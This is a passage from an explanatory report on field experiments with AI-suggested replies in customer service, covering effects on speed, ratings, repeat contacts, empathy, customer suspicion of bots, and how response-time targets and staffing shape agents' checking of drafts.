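Many agents with the assistant rarely used it, so the effect of having access to suggestions differs from the effect of using them. Suppose sending a suggestion shortens a chat by 20 seconds, and agents send one in a quarter of their chats. Giving them the assistant would then shorten the average chat by only 5 seconds. A researcher can recover the 20-second effect by dividing 5 seconds by a quarter.

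Simply comparing chats with and without a suggestion would be misleading, because agents with poor ratings used the assistant more. Those chats might have gone badly for other reasons. Ni and colleagues instead used the random assignment of access to estimate both effects:

| | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
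| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | no change | no change |

Access to suggested replies saved about 3 seconds in identifying the issue and 5 seconds over the whole chat. Ratings rose by the equivalent of one extra star from one in every 24 customers who left a rating. The 95% confidence interval for the change in repeat contacts runs from a fall of about 0.4 percentage points to a rise of about 0.4, so access almost certainly made little difference to the average.

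The estimated effects of using the assistant depend on the assumption that it affects only the chats in which agents send a suggestion. Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among agents who never used the assistant, which supports this assumption, but those agents may have ignored the suggestions completely. Other agents may have read a suggestion, understood the problem sooner and typed their own reply, which counts as not using the assistant. If this happened often, the estimates exaggerate the effect of sending a suggestion. The estimated effects of having access to the assistant don't have this problem.

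Agents' use of suggestions also led customers to send shorter messages and fewer pictures, and to answer more often with something like "yes" or "okay". Agents replied faster, including at the end of the chat, when the assistant no longer offered suggestions, but they spent as much time typing as before.

Customers do less work when they only have to confirm a correct diagnosis, but they may leave out something important that they would have mentioned in a full description of the problem. If the first message to the customer with the coat is "Would you like to return your order?", she may answer "yes" and forget to mention the double charge. Repeat contacts did not rise on average, which suggests that such omissions were uncommon or that agents usually found the missing information later.

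### The best-rated agents

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into five equal groups by their average rating before the experiment. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effects of access.

| Earlier ratings | Chats with a suggestion used | Average rating before | Average rating with assistant | Effect on rating | Effect on repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 | none |
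| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Third | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The lowest-rated agents appear to have improved greatly, while the best-rated ones got worse ratings and more repeat contacts. That increase in repeat contacts is the only statistically significant effect in the last column.

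Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted the best-rated agents' attention. They doubt that these agents relied on it too much, since they used it less than most others and were about as selective. Taobao agents had an average of 2.7 chats open when a new one began. Using suggestions made the best-rated agents spend about 27% longer on other chats before returning to a customer, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Their replies took 9% longer. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which would make sense if customers got tired of waiting and started again.

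This explanation is plausible. Ni and colleagues cite *When More Is Less*, a field study of live chat by Goes and colleagues (2018), as evidence that handling several chats at once delays replies and makes customers less satisfied. But the interruptions seem far too small to explain the drop in ratings. Before the experiment, a 27% increase in time away from a chat was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, while the estimated effect of using a suggestion in every chat was a drop of 1.5 points for the best-rated agents.

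Some of the pattern may instead be regression to the mean. Agents with the highest ratings in any four-week period owe them partly to luck, so their ratings tend to fall afterwards. The lowest ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Comparing each group with agents who had similar earlier ratings but no assistant would remove this effect. The adjustments listed for the published regressions cover differences between agents and between days, but not how each group's ratings would have changed without the assistant.

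The estimates are also implausibly large. If they were right, an agent in the lowest-rated group who used a suggestion in every chat would gain 2.1 points and reach an average of about 4.3, higher than the best-rated group's 4.0. Two lines of text at the start of a chat are unlikely to raise ratings that much. Regression to the mean could also explain why the best-rated agents spent more time away from each chat, since they may have earned their high ratings in weeks when they had few interruptions.

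None of this undermines the average results for all agents, because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random. The small declines among the best agents at the software company are also some independent evidence that suggestions can make good agents worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean there by plotting problems solved per hour, which rose among agents of all skill levels after they got the tool, rather than falling among the best. The check did not cover solution rates or satisfaction, which declined slightly among the best agents.

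### Routine text or automation bias?

On an average working day, Alibaba's agents sent unedited suggestions in 22% of their chats and edited ones in 7%. Over the four weeks, they sent unedited suggestions more often but edited ones about as often as before. About 18% of agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

Editing a short suggestion is often not worth the trouble, so sending it unchanged doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has stopped thinking. Agents could send a suggestion with one click but had to copy it before they could change it. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre, where AI drafted the written record of each call. One worker said that typing the text from scratch might have been faster than cutting the unnecessary parts, but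 also warned that accepting the system's default suggestions without checking them would lead to many errors.

Many of Alibaba's suggestions also carried little risk. Nearly a quarter were general phrases, such as asking how the agent could help or offering to chase a delay. An agent who sends "How may I help you?" without editing it is not showing automation bias. Even a wrong diagnosis may do little harm if the agent presents it as a question, because a customer who is asked about a refund can reply that they want an exchange. The customer with the coat is worse off, because she may not know that the promotion gave her 30 days and has no reason to question a refusal.

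Ni and colleagues compared the issue named in each suggestion with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. The second figure should have been much lower if agents had been carefully rejecting wrong diagnoses. The overall rate of use implies that about a third of suggestions did not match, so agents must have sent many mismatched ones.

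Not all of these mismatches were errors. The researchers identified the AI's diagnosis by searching for keywords, and counted general phrases as mismatches unless the customer was making contact for the first time. A polite offer to chase a parcel could therefore count as a wrong diagnosis. The count may also have missed some errors, because an agent who accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis might have recorded the same wrong category. The small gap is a reason to suspect that agents often didn't check suggestions carefully, but it doesn't show how many wrong ones they sent.

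Agents took 6 to 8 seconds on average to decide on a suggestion. That is long enough to read two lines but probably not to look much up, although some agents would already have read the order history.

Agents' survey answers fit the idea that people rely on AI more when they are busy, but records from the experiment point the other way. In a survey that Alibaba conducted five months after the experiment, 67% of 834 agents said they tended to follow the assistant at peak times or under a heavy workload, and only 9% said they did so when work was light. During the experiment, the same agent was about 0.6 percentage points less likely to use a suggestion for each additional chat they had open. The busiest agents may not have had time to look at the suggestions. The survey answers may also reflect how agents thought they used the assistant, or how they used it after several more months of practice.

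The growth in unedited sending could mean that agents were learning when to trust the assistant, or that clicking was becoming a habit. Learning would have increased unedited sending mainly for matching suggestions over the four weeks, while habit would have increased it for both matching and non-matching ones. A better test would compare a random sample of sent suggestions with the order records and the shop's rules.

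### Why ratings rose and repeat contacts did not

Ni and colleagues' main explanation for the gap is that the assistant changed the conversation but not the solutions agents could offer. Alibaba's procedures, which did not change during the experiment, determine what an agent may do about a late refund or a broken product. If the rules don't allow a refund, the assistant can help the agent say so sooner and more clearly, but the customer still doesn't get the money.

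The assistant also helped only with identifying the issue, which took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Agents may spend much of the remaining time contacting a seller or getting approval for a solution. Saving 3 seconds at the start may make the agent seem more competent without making the seller more likely to cooperate.

Ratings can also fall with little change in repeat contacts, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In this later Alibaba experiment, agents supervised an AI that handled some chats by itself, and those chats received much lower ratings. How customers react to AI help may depend on what has already gone wrong, as Zhang and Narayandas found in the experiment described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

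Different measures of customers' experience don't always agree. At the software company, customers wrote noticeably friendlier messages to agents who had the tool, and requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Yet customers were no more likely to say they would recommend the agent. Satisfaction was already high, which may have left little room for improvement. Customers can also be pleasant to an agent and still be unhappy with the outcome.

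Repeat contacts come closer to showing whether a problem was solved, since customers are likely to get in touch again when the first contact fails to solve it, as Hu, Allon and Bassamboo (2022) note in *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers*. But some customers come back because a promised refund hasn't arrived yet, even though the agent did everything right, and others give up after a bad answer. On Taobao, 38% of chats led to another contact within three days, and many of these contacts may have had little to do with the wording or accuracy of the agent's first reply.

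The measure is especially poor at detecting wrong answers that customers believe. Suppose an agent sends a suggested reply that wrongly says the return period for a coat has passed. The customer keeps the coat and gives the agent five stars because the reply was prompt and polite. The company also records a short chat and no repeat contact. If the agent had checked the order and told her that she had 30 days, the chat would have taken longer, and she might have written again the next day to ask where her refund was.

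## Empathy, and how customers read a fast reply

An AI can draft "I understand how frustrating this must be" for the customer with the coat before the agent has read her message. Researchers use "empathy" to mean several things, and this reply has only one of them, caring words. Another is attention, the effort a worker makes to understand the other person's situation, which might lead the agent to notice that the shop charged her card twice. A third is what the recipient feels, such as whether she thinks anyone has listened to her.

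An agent can pay close attention and solve the customer's whole problem in a curt reply, or refuse a request warmly and get the return period wrong. Most experiments measure only the agent's words, because software can count them in thousands of chats.

### Faster and kinder replies at a meal-delivery company

In 2021, Zhang and Narayandas tested AI-suggested replies at an American company that delivers prepared meals. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Their companion study, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, describes the tool. Its developer, L.ai, grew out of Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers mental health support by text message. The suggestions followed four steps: an offer to help, an apology, a phrase that validates the customer's feelings, and thanks. The company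 did not tell customers that AI was involved.

The company gave each agent the tool on a randomly chosen date between 18 January and 29 September, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The experiment's appendix, *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, shows that an agent's experience and earlier speed did not predict the date. This makes the comparison more reliable than the one at the software company, where managers decided who went first.

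Agents with AI took 22% less time to answer each message, and they sent more messages. Other methods of analysis in the appendix give a time saving of about 16% to 33%. New agents gained most. The researchers estimate that a hypothetical brand-new agent would take 70% less time. When they split the agents at the median of 190 days' experience, the saving was about 36% for the newer half and 28% for the rest.

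AI also made customers' last messages more positive, raising their sentiment score by about 0.45 points. The highest possible score was 2, and the researchers adjusted for how each customer sounded at the start of the chat. This score is the closest the experiment came to measuring what customers felt, but many chats end with "Thank you" or "No, that's everything", which an unhappy customer may also write out of politeness.

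The improvement depended on what the customer wanted. It was about 0.41 points when customers asked to cancel a subscription, partly because the AI helped agents find alternatives. When one customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, the AI suggested offering a plan with low-fat meals.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary reports that sentiment "barely improved" for customers complaining again about the same problem. The estimate in the appendix is about 0.26 points, but it is too imprecise to rule out that these customers benefited as much as others. The explanation for a smaller benefit is still convincing. With AI, agents gave these customers much more information and slightly more empathy, but no more solutions. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries, and the AI could trace the problem to the opening of a new fulfilment centre. The agent offered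 credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company planned to do. As at Alibaba, the tool could improve the conversation without changing what the agent could fix.

### What an empathy score counts

The researchers also used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label whether each of the agents' messages was empathic and whether it gave information or a solution. A chat's empathy score was the number of empathic messages in it. AI raised all three scores, and empathy rose most.

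Because agents with AI sent more messages, their empathy scores could have risen even if the average message was no kinder. The tool was also designed to suggest apologies and validating phrases, so a higher score partly shows that agents used it. An apology counts the same whether the agent thought about the customer's problem or clicked the first suggestion.

Llama often labeled ordinary politeness as empathy. Zhang and Narayandas revised its instructions over three rounds, and after each round two people checked 200 of its labels. The final instructions still contradict themselves. They treat "Thank you" as too generic to count as empathy, but one of their examples labels "Thank you. Let me check that here. One moment." as empathic. Another example labels a message that includes "I understand your concern" as not empathic.

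In a comparison on 1,000 conversations, Llama agreed with GPT-4o and Claude slightly less often about empathy than about information or solutions, and it tended to label more messages as empathic. Llama probably mislabeled messages as empathic more often when agents had AI, because the tool kept suggesting offers of help and thanks. This could create a false difference between agents with and without AI. Even if the language models agreed, their labels might not match what customers feel, since the models may all be labeling the same stock phrases as empathic.

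Empathic messages were much more closely associated with a friendly ending than solutions were. The customer's final sentiment was 0.38 points higher when the number of empathic messages in a chat was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between chats), but only 0.08 points higher when the number of solutions was one standard deviation higher. A simple explanation is that people answer politeness with politeness, and that the last message comes too early to show whether the solution worked. Another possible explanation, that customers care more about tone than about solutions, seems unlikely for someone who is owed a refund.

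The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary presents the results as evidence that AI freed agents to engage more deeply with customers. That is possible, but nobody measured the agents' attention. Agents also sent more suggestions word for word as the day went on. The share had risen by about 2.7 percentage points after 50 chats, which the researchers think may be due to fatigue. The later Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues has a similar measurement limitation, because it used a language model to judge workers' effort and empathy from the text of 7,541 chats.

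### How the agents felt

In their companion study, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at the meal company to rate their mood at the end of each working day, from "very unhappy" to "very happy". The ratings give some idea of what the work was like for the agents, but they don't measure any of the three kinds of empathy.

AI made both bad days and very good days less common. It roughly doubled the odds that an agent would report a neutral or fairly good day instead of a bad one. Among good days, it reduced the odds of a "very happy" one by about 60%. For example, if 30% of an agent's good days had been very happy, that share would have fallen to about 14%.

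The researchers think AI made the job less stressful but also less fulfilling. In interviews, agents said they found it rewarding to solve customers' problems. An agent who clicks on a suggested apology and then a suggested solution may wonder whether they or the AI helped the customer. This explanation is plausible, but the mood ratings can't distinguish it from others, such as a fear of being replaced.

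Agents who worked only in chat felt better on average after they got AI, especially if they were new. Those who also answered phone calls or emails felt worse overall. They were happier on days when they worked in chat but less happy on days when they didn't, perhaps because AI had made the other work seem harder by comparison. The company did not randomly assign agents to channels, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

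AI can also write empathetic messages to the worker. *AI on My Shoulder* (Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested Pro-Pilot, an assistant based on GPT-4o that supports customer service workers dealing with rude customers. The paper distinguishes two kinds of emotional labour (managing one's feelings as part of a job). In surface acting, workers hide their irritation behind a polite reply. In deep acting, they change how they see the situation, for instance by considering that the customer may be worried about money. Pro-Pilot is meant to encourage deep acting, whereas a suggested apology makes surface acting easier.

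The researchers used real complaints to invent disputes with rude customers of airlines, hotels and mobile companies. They then collected messages of support from Pro-Pilot and from people who worked in customer service. A group of 143 service workers rated Pro-Pilot's messages as more sincere than the human ones and more useful for deciding what to do. Another 20 tried Pro-Pilot in a simulation and said it helped them avoid negative thoughts and see customers as human beings. They also said it could not replace a colleague who had been through the same thing.

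These workers received the empathy themselves, so their ratings are a better measure of feeling supported than a count of kind phrases. But the customers were simulated, and a worker may find such messages less comforting after months of real abuse. Employers could also use a tool like this to make bad working conditions bearable instead of improving them.

*ProxyLLM* (2024) proposes softening customers' hostile messages before agents read them, while keeping the originals intact. This could spare agents some distress, but they might also miss how serious a problem is. If the customer with the coat writes in capitals that this is her fourth message, a calm summary might not show how angry she is.

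### Suggestions for people who offer support

An earlier experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), tested AI suggestions where empathy is the main purpose of the reply. The participants were 300 users of TalkLife, a website where people support each other through mental health problems, and each wrote replies to ten old posts. After brief training in empathy, 139 could ask an AI called HAILEY for suggestions, while the other 161 wrote alone. HAILEY suggested changes to the person's own draft, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question about whether the post's author had spoken to their boss.

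Replies from people with AI averaged 1.77 on an automated empathy score from 0 to 6, about 20% higher than the 1.48 average for replies from people without it. When other TalkLife users compared the replies, they judged the AI-assisted one more empathic 47% of the time, the unassisted one 37% of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases.

People who said they found it hard to write supportive replies seemed to gain most, scoring 1.74 with AI and 1.25 without it. However, they reported this difficulty only after the experiment, and AI may have made writing easy enough that some people didn't report it. Those who reported difficulty with AI may therefore not be comparable to those who reported it without AI.

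The 20% gain from AI, or 0.29 points, is also smaller than the gap between replies by participants who wrote without AI and the replies people had originally posted to the same messages on TalkLife. The original replies averaged 1.11, and the participants without AI scored 0.37 points higher. They had received training, had volunteered for a study and knew they were supposed to be empathic. Any of these may have helped, and a company that wants kinder replies could try training its agents as well as giving them software.

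Sharma and colleagues measured caring words in the replies, not whether the original posters, who never received them, felt heard. The raters came from the same website and may have had similar problems, but judging a stranger's reply is easier than being comforted by one.

Participants' comments suggest that AI could either help or hinder attention. One noticed their own habit of jumping straight to advice and resolved to work on it. Another complained that HAILEY's suggestions kept implying they had been through the same problem as the person they were trying to help. Accepting such a suggestion would make the reply sound more empathic, but the reply would be untrue.

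In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), a later study of AI suggestions for peer supporters, some participants preferred to use their own experience and keep control of the emotional tone. There was also a worry that copying suggestions word for word would turn a conversation into "robot talking to robot". The study warns that suggestions may shift a supporter's effort rather than reduce it, because the supporter has to deal with the AI while managing the conversation.

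More recent work has used AI for practice instead. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 people practised supporting an AI playing someone in trouble, and the researchers tested the effect of personal feedback from an AI coach. The paper argues that people should develop this skill instead of outsourcing it. It also cites research showing that people rated AI replies as more empathic than the average human reply when they did not know who had written them, but felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI.

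### Smart replies and suspicion

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied what happens when people only suspect that AI is involved. They asked 219 pairs of online workers to discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly chose which participants could use smart replies, short suggestions from a Google system that they could send with one click. Participants couldn't see whether their partner had smart replies.

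People with smart replies sent about 10% more messages per minute. When partners used more smart replies, participants rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But participants who thought their partner often used smart replies gave lower ratings on both measures, regardless of how much the partner had actually used them. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

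The evidence that actual use improved how recipients felt is fairly good, because it comes from random assignment. The words themselves may not have caused the improvement, though, since partners with smart replies also answered faster, and participants may have liked them for that. The evidence that suspicion does harm is weaker, because someone who finds a partner cold or unhelpful may conclude that the partner is using canned replies, in which case the bad impression caused the suspicion.

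Smart replies tend to be positive and generic. *Who Wrote this?* (2022) notes that early versions of Google's system were "overly affectionate" and that its developers added filters for emotional statements. The developers also made the system offer a negative suggestion when the leading ones were all positive. In a second experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, with 291 pairs, negative smart replies made conversations more negative than Google's smart replies did. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those without any, so the evidence that ordinary smart replies make people write more warmly is mixed.

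The review *Human 2.0?* argues that people object less to AI itself than to the idea that someone has outsourced a personal effort. This would explain why the same sentence can please a reader who thinks a person wrote it and annoy one who doesn't. It also suggests that suspicion might matter less when customers expect little personal effort, as when they ask for a tracking number.

### When a quick answer looks like another bot

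Customers at the meal company often dealt with a chatbot before they reached a person. When the chatbot had failed to help, very fast replies from an AI-assisted agent made customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their sentiment.

A customer can reasonably treat a fast reply as evidence that she is talking to a bot. Suppose she believes that a bot always answers within five seconds and that a person does so one time in ten. A reply that fast is then ten times as likely from a bot as from a person. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a bot, the reply raises it to 53%. If a chatbot has just failed her and she starts at 50%, the reply raises it to 91%.

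A customer may mistake a person's fast reply for an automated one because she assumes that people can't usually answer so quickly. A 60-word message takes a minute and a half to type at 40 words a minute, but an agent with a suggested reply can send it in a few seconds. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on mobile phones, found that people produced about five more characters per second when AI generated whole replies. As such tools spread, customers may learn that a fast reply can come from a person, but they may then wonder whether that person read their message.

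Customers who suspect they are dealing with a bot can think less of the service even if it is just as good. Wharton's guide to chatbots reports that people rated chatbots 8.5% lower than humans for the same service because they saw the chatbots as a way for the company to cut costs. Customers who have already had a chatbot fail them also have reason to worry that another will fail in the same way.

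The evidence that a delay helps is weaker than the evidence that AI makes agents faster, because the company randomised access to AI but not the length of each pause. Agents were also about 1.8 percentage points less likely to use AI suggestions after a chatbot failure, either because they trusted the AI less or because they thought the customer would dislike it. Slow replies may therefore have included more messages that agents wrote themselves, and customers may have responded to the better fit of those messages as well as to the delay.

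### Waiting as a sign of thought

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each chatbot answer to begin. Everyone used GPT-4o to help with three tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and the text appeared at the same speed once an answer began.

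Participants rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Participants also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, at 6.44 compared with 6.19. The wait made no significant difference to the other five ratings, including trust, or to how people used the chatbot.

Participants' comments help explain the result. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. They could not see how much work went into an answer, so they used time as a clue. Another 63 said the delay had little or no effect. Some participants thought the system might be faulty. Participants rarely complained of frustration, but did so more often when waits were longer.

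The effect on thoughtfulness ratings is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and lengthening the delay from 9 to 20 seconds added almost nothing. A short pause may improve the impression an answer makes, but there is no sign that each extra second helps. The ratings are also not evidence that slower answers were more thoughtful, because the software had only delayed them.

Tan and colleagues tested waiting for a chatbot, and customers may read the same pause differently when they are waiting for a person. People know that other customers don't distract a chatbot, so its delay can look like extra computation. A human agent who takes 20 seconds may be reading the order record, typing, or answering two other customers. A customer with a simple question may see that delay as neglect, while one who has described a complicated problem may find an instant answer insulting.

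The participants also knew they were talking to a bot, so they had no reason to wonder about it. The customers at the meal company may have preferred slower replies because a delay made the agent seem human, not because it made the answer seem thoughtful. If customers mainly want to know that a person is there, the agent could show this quickly by mentioning a detail that the chatbot had misunderstood. But if they want signs of effort, a reply that arrives too soon might seem careless even when it is obviously from a person.

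### Adding a delay on purpose

Zhang and Narayandas suggest that companies could slow down AI suggestions after a chatbot has failed. In their experiment, this might have corrected customers' false belief that they were talking to a bot rather than a person. A manager could argue that a ten-second pause does no harm if it helps customers believe the truth and leave the chat happier.

But the pause can also mislead a customer into thinking that the agent typed the reply or thought carefully about her case, when the agent had clicked on a suggestion and the software had delayed it. She might then trust a wrong answer more than if she had known how it was written. In the case of the coat, a delay could make the agent's wrong answer about the 14-day limit look carefully checked.

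Artificial delays also take up customers' time. If a company handles 1,000 chats a day, adding ten seconds to each of ten replies per chat would make customers wait almost 28 more hours a day in total. Some would barely notice, but a person trying to stop a payment before it goes through might care a great deal. The company chooses the delay for everyone, and customers can't object to it if they don't know it is deliberate.

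As an alternative, the researchers propose telling customers that a person is handling the chat and that AI only offers suggestions. This corrects the same mistake without making anyone wait, although it might put off customers who dislike any use of AI. Wharton's guide reports that people rated chatbots' service 37% higher when the company highlighted an advantage such as speed or freedom from errors. An explanation might similarly help customers accept fast replies from AI-assisted agents, but the result concerns chatbots, and the company would have to describe its agents' role truthfully.

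A pause before replying is easier to defend when the agent uses it to check the suggested answer. Suppose the software suggests refusing a return, based on the wrong return period, and holds the suggestion back for 20 seconds. If the agent does nothing in that time, the reply seems careful to the customer but gives her the wrong return period. If the agent opens the order record instead, the customer waits just as long but learns that she has 30 days.

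## Response-time targets, workload and pay

An employer that gives its agents suggested replies also decides how to use the time this saves. It can leave that time with the agents, who may use it to check drafts, or send them more customers. Its response-time targets and pay also affect how much an agent loses by stopping to check.

### Three measures of speed

For phone calls, average handle time is the total talk time, hold time and after-call work, divided by the number of calls. Typical averages are six to eight minutes, according to *What is average handling time (AHT)?*, a guide from Webex, which sells call-centre software. For live chat, the total includes time spent waiting for the customer to reply, when the agent may be helping someone else.

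First response time is how long a customer waits for the first reply. Companies differ on whether an automatic acknowledgement counts. Service level is the share of contacts that agents answer within a set time, and a common target is 80% of calls within 20 seconds.

Suppose the customer with the coat waits 40 seconds for a greeting and chats for six minutes, and the agent then spends a minute writing notes. The first response time is 40 seconds, the handle time is seven minutes, and the contact misses a 20-second service level. All three results would be the same whether the agent told her she had 14 days or 30.

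### Who gets the time that AI saves

Occupancy is the share of agents' working time that contacts take up:

occupancy = (contacts per hour × handle time in seconds) / (3,600 × agents)

Suppose 30 agents receive 200 contacts an hour and spend 480 seconds on each. Together they spend 96,000 of their 108,000 available seconds on contacts, an occupancy of 89%. AI then cuts handle time by 5%, which is between the savings of about 1% at Alibaba and 9% at the software company. Handle time falls to 456 seconds and occupancy to 84%. If the employer then removes two agents, occupancy rises to 90%.

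| | Occupancy | Free time per contact | Average wait | Answered within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents, no AI | 89% | 60 seconds | 62 seconds | 63% |
| 30 agents with AI | 84% | 84 seconds | 27 seconds | 77% |
| 28 agents with AI | 90% | 48 seconds | 86 seconds | 55% |

The last two columns come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes contacts arrive at random, agents take one at a time and no customer gives up waiting. Agents who handle several chats at once have more capacity than the occupancy formula implies, so a chat team would have to adjust these figures.

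With 30 agents, customers get some of the saved time as shorter waits and agents get some as time between customers. With 28, the employer gets all of the saved time and a little more. Occupancy is then 90%, close to the original 89%, but the average wait is about 40% longer because the smaller team has less spare capacity when several customers arrive together.

The staffing decision also determines whether agents can check every draft. Suppose these handle times exclude checking the order record, and agents start spending 60 seconds on that check in every contact. Thirty agents without AI would have no free time left, and the queue would keep growing. With AI, the same 30 would be busy 96% of the time, which is unpleasant but feasible. The team of 28 would need 102% of its working hours.

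The savings don't always last for employers. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024. The AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations, and Klarna later brought people back.

### How a target changes the price of a check

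A response-time target makes each second more valuable to an agent, who then checks less even if the drafts are no better.

Suppose an agent handles 50 chats in a shift and earns a $25 bonus if the average is no more than 420 seconds. If the agent would average 415 seconds without any checks, there are 250 seconds to spare over the shift, enough for four one-minute checks. With a fifth, the agent would lose the bonus. Using the earlier figures of 1 cent a second and a 4% chance of catching an error, an ordinary check is worthwhile if a mistake would cost the agent more than $15, but the fifth is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $640.

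A target like this most affects agents who are close to the limit, because someone averaging 350 seconds has time to spare and someone averaging 500 has already lost the bonus. A limit on the average, unlike a limit on every case, also lets an agent save time on easy questions and use it on a difficult one. A target for first response time mainly affects the opening message, and the quickest way to meet it is to send whatever draft is on the screen.

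Employers can also tighten targets after introducing AI. Suppose half the agents on a team send AI drafts unread and each average 450 seconds per reply, while the other half check the drafts and each average 510. If the employer sets the new target at the team's average of 480, every agent who checks will miss it.

Contact Center Pipeline's *Average Handle Time vs. Human Time*, an article by a call-centre trainer, warns that focusing narrowly on shorter calls can leave more problems unsolved and make customers call back. This is a practitioner's opinion, but repeat contacts can use up the time saved. In the staffing example, about 11 extra contacts an hour would cancel the AI's entire benefit.

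Yet an employer who counted only working time might want agents to skip the check. A 60-second check that catches an error in 4% of chats would prevent at most 4 repeat contacts per 100 chats, saving about 18 seconds per chat. Measures of speed don't include the remaining benefit, which goes to customers who would have believed a wrong answer and never contacted support again.

### Less time, with no AI involved

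The best evidence that tight time limits make workers check less carefully comes from the US patent office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied patent examiners, who search for earlier inventions and decide whether a new one deserves a patent. Examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application, but each promotion to a higher grade reduces the time the office allows them, typically by 10% to 15%.

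Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality. Promotion also brings experience and more independence, either of which could change how an examiner works. Comparing each examiner's work before and after promotion and adjusting for experience reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

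The result probably carries over to suggested replies, because approving is quicker than rejecting in both jobs. Patent law requires an examiner to find and explain a reason for refusing an application, but not for granting one. An agent who rejects a draft has to write something else. But an examiner who loses two of 19 hours can still do a shorter search, whereas an agent with a few spare seconds may have to either open the record or skip it.

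Workload can have a similar effect without any explicit target. Wang and colleagues note that, in the live-chat study by Goes and colleagues, handling several chats at once made service slower and worse but let agents serve more customers. Suppose an agent with one chat open at a time finishes each in 480 seconds, or 7.5 an hour. With three open, each might take 900 seconds, but the agent would finish 12 an hour. Output rises by 60%, while each customer's chat takes almost twice as long. Agents also take on more chats when the queue is long, so the effect of handling several at once is hard to separate from the effect of a busy day.

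No published workplace experiment appears to have varied response-time targets and AI suggestions together. The laboratory studies with timers come closest, but their participants had no queue, no manager and little to lose. A company could run this experiment by randomly assigning agents a strict target, AI drafts, both or neither, and planting errors in a few of the drafts. If the target increased mistakes much more among agents with drafts than among those without, it would be making agents both careless and too reliant on the AI. Until then, the claim that targets increase automation bias at work depends on combining the patent and chat evidence with laboratory results.

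### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

The Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how workers divide their attention when they are responsible for an AI's conversations as well as their own, though it didn't vary targets. It covered 647 customer service workers on Taobao and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The AI wrote to customers and carried out tasks by itself, unlike the suggestion box in Alibaba's earlier experiment.

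The system handled only chats about standardised problems, which Wang and colleagues call AI-eligible. These made up less than 10% of chats, and workers handled the rest. For the first two weeks of August, no workers had the AI. Alibaba then gave it to 302 randomly chosen workers for 17 days, while the other 345 continued to handle every chat themselves.

Each AI-eligible chat had a human supervisor who could watch it on a separate screen and take over at any time. Since supervisors could not follow every conversation, an algorithm also monitored the chats and handed one over when it detected a risk of failure. The handover was called a technical escalation if the problem was beyond the AI's abilities, and an emotional escalation if the customer had expressed frustration or dissatisfaction.

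AI shortened the average chat and had little effect on whether customers made contact again about the same issue within seven days. But customers gave much lower ratings to AI-eligible chats. Across all chats, service became faster and quality did not change materially, partly because few chats were AI-eligible and partly because ratings improved on the others.

When the algorithm failed for technical reasons, the workers who took over were somewhat slower but maintained the quality of service. They did much worse with customers who were already annoyed when the algorithm handed them over. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Their messages also made up a smaller share of the conversation, but this is a weak sign of low effort. If the AI has already exchanged ten messages with a customer, a person who takes over will contribute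 a smaller share even when they work just as hard.

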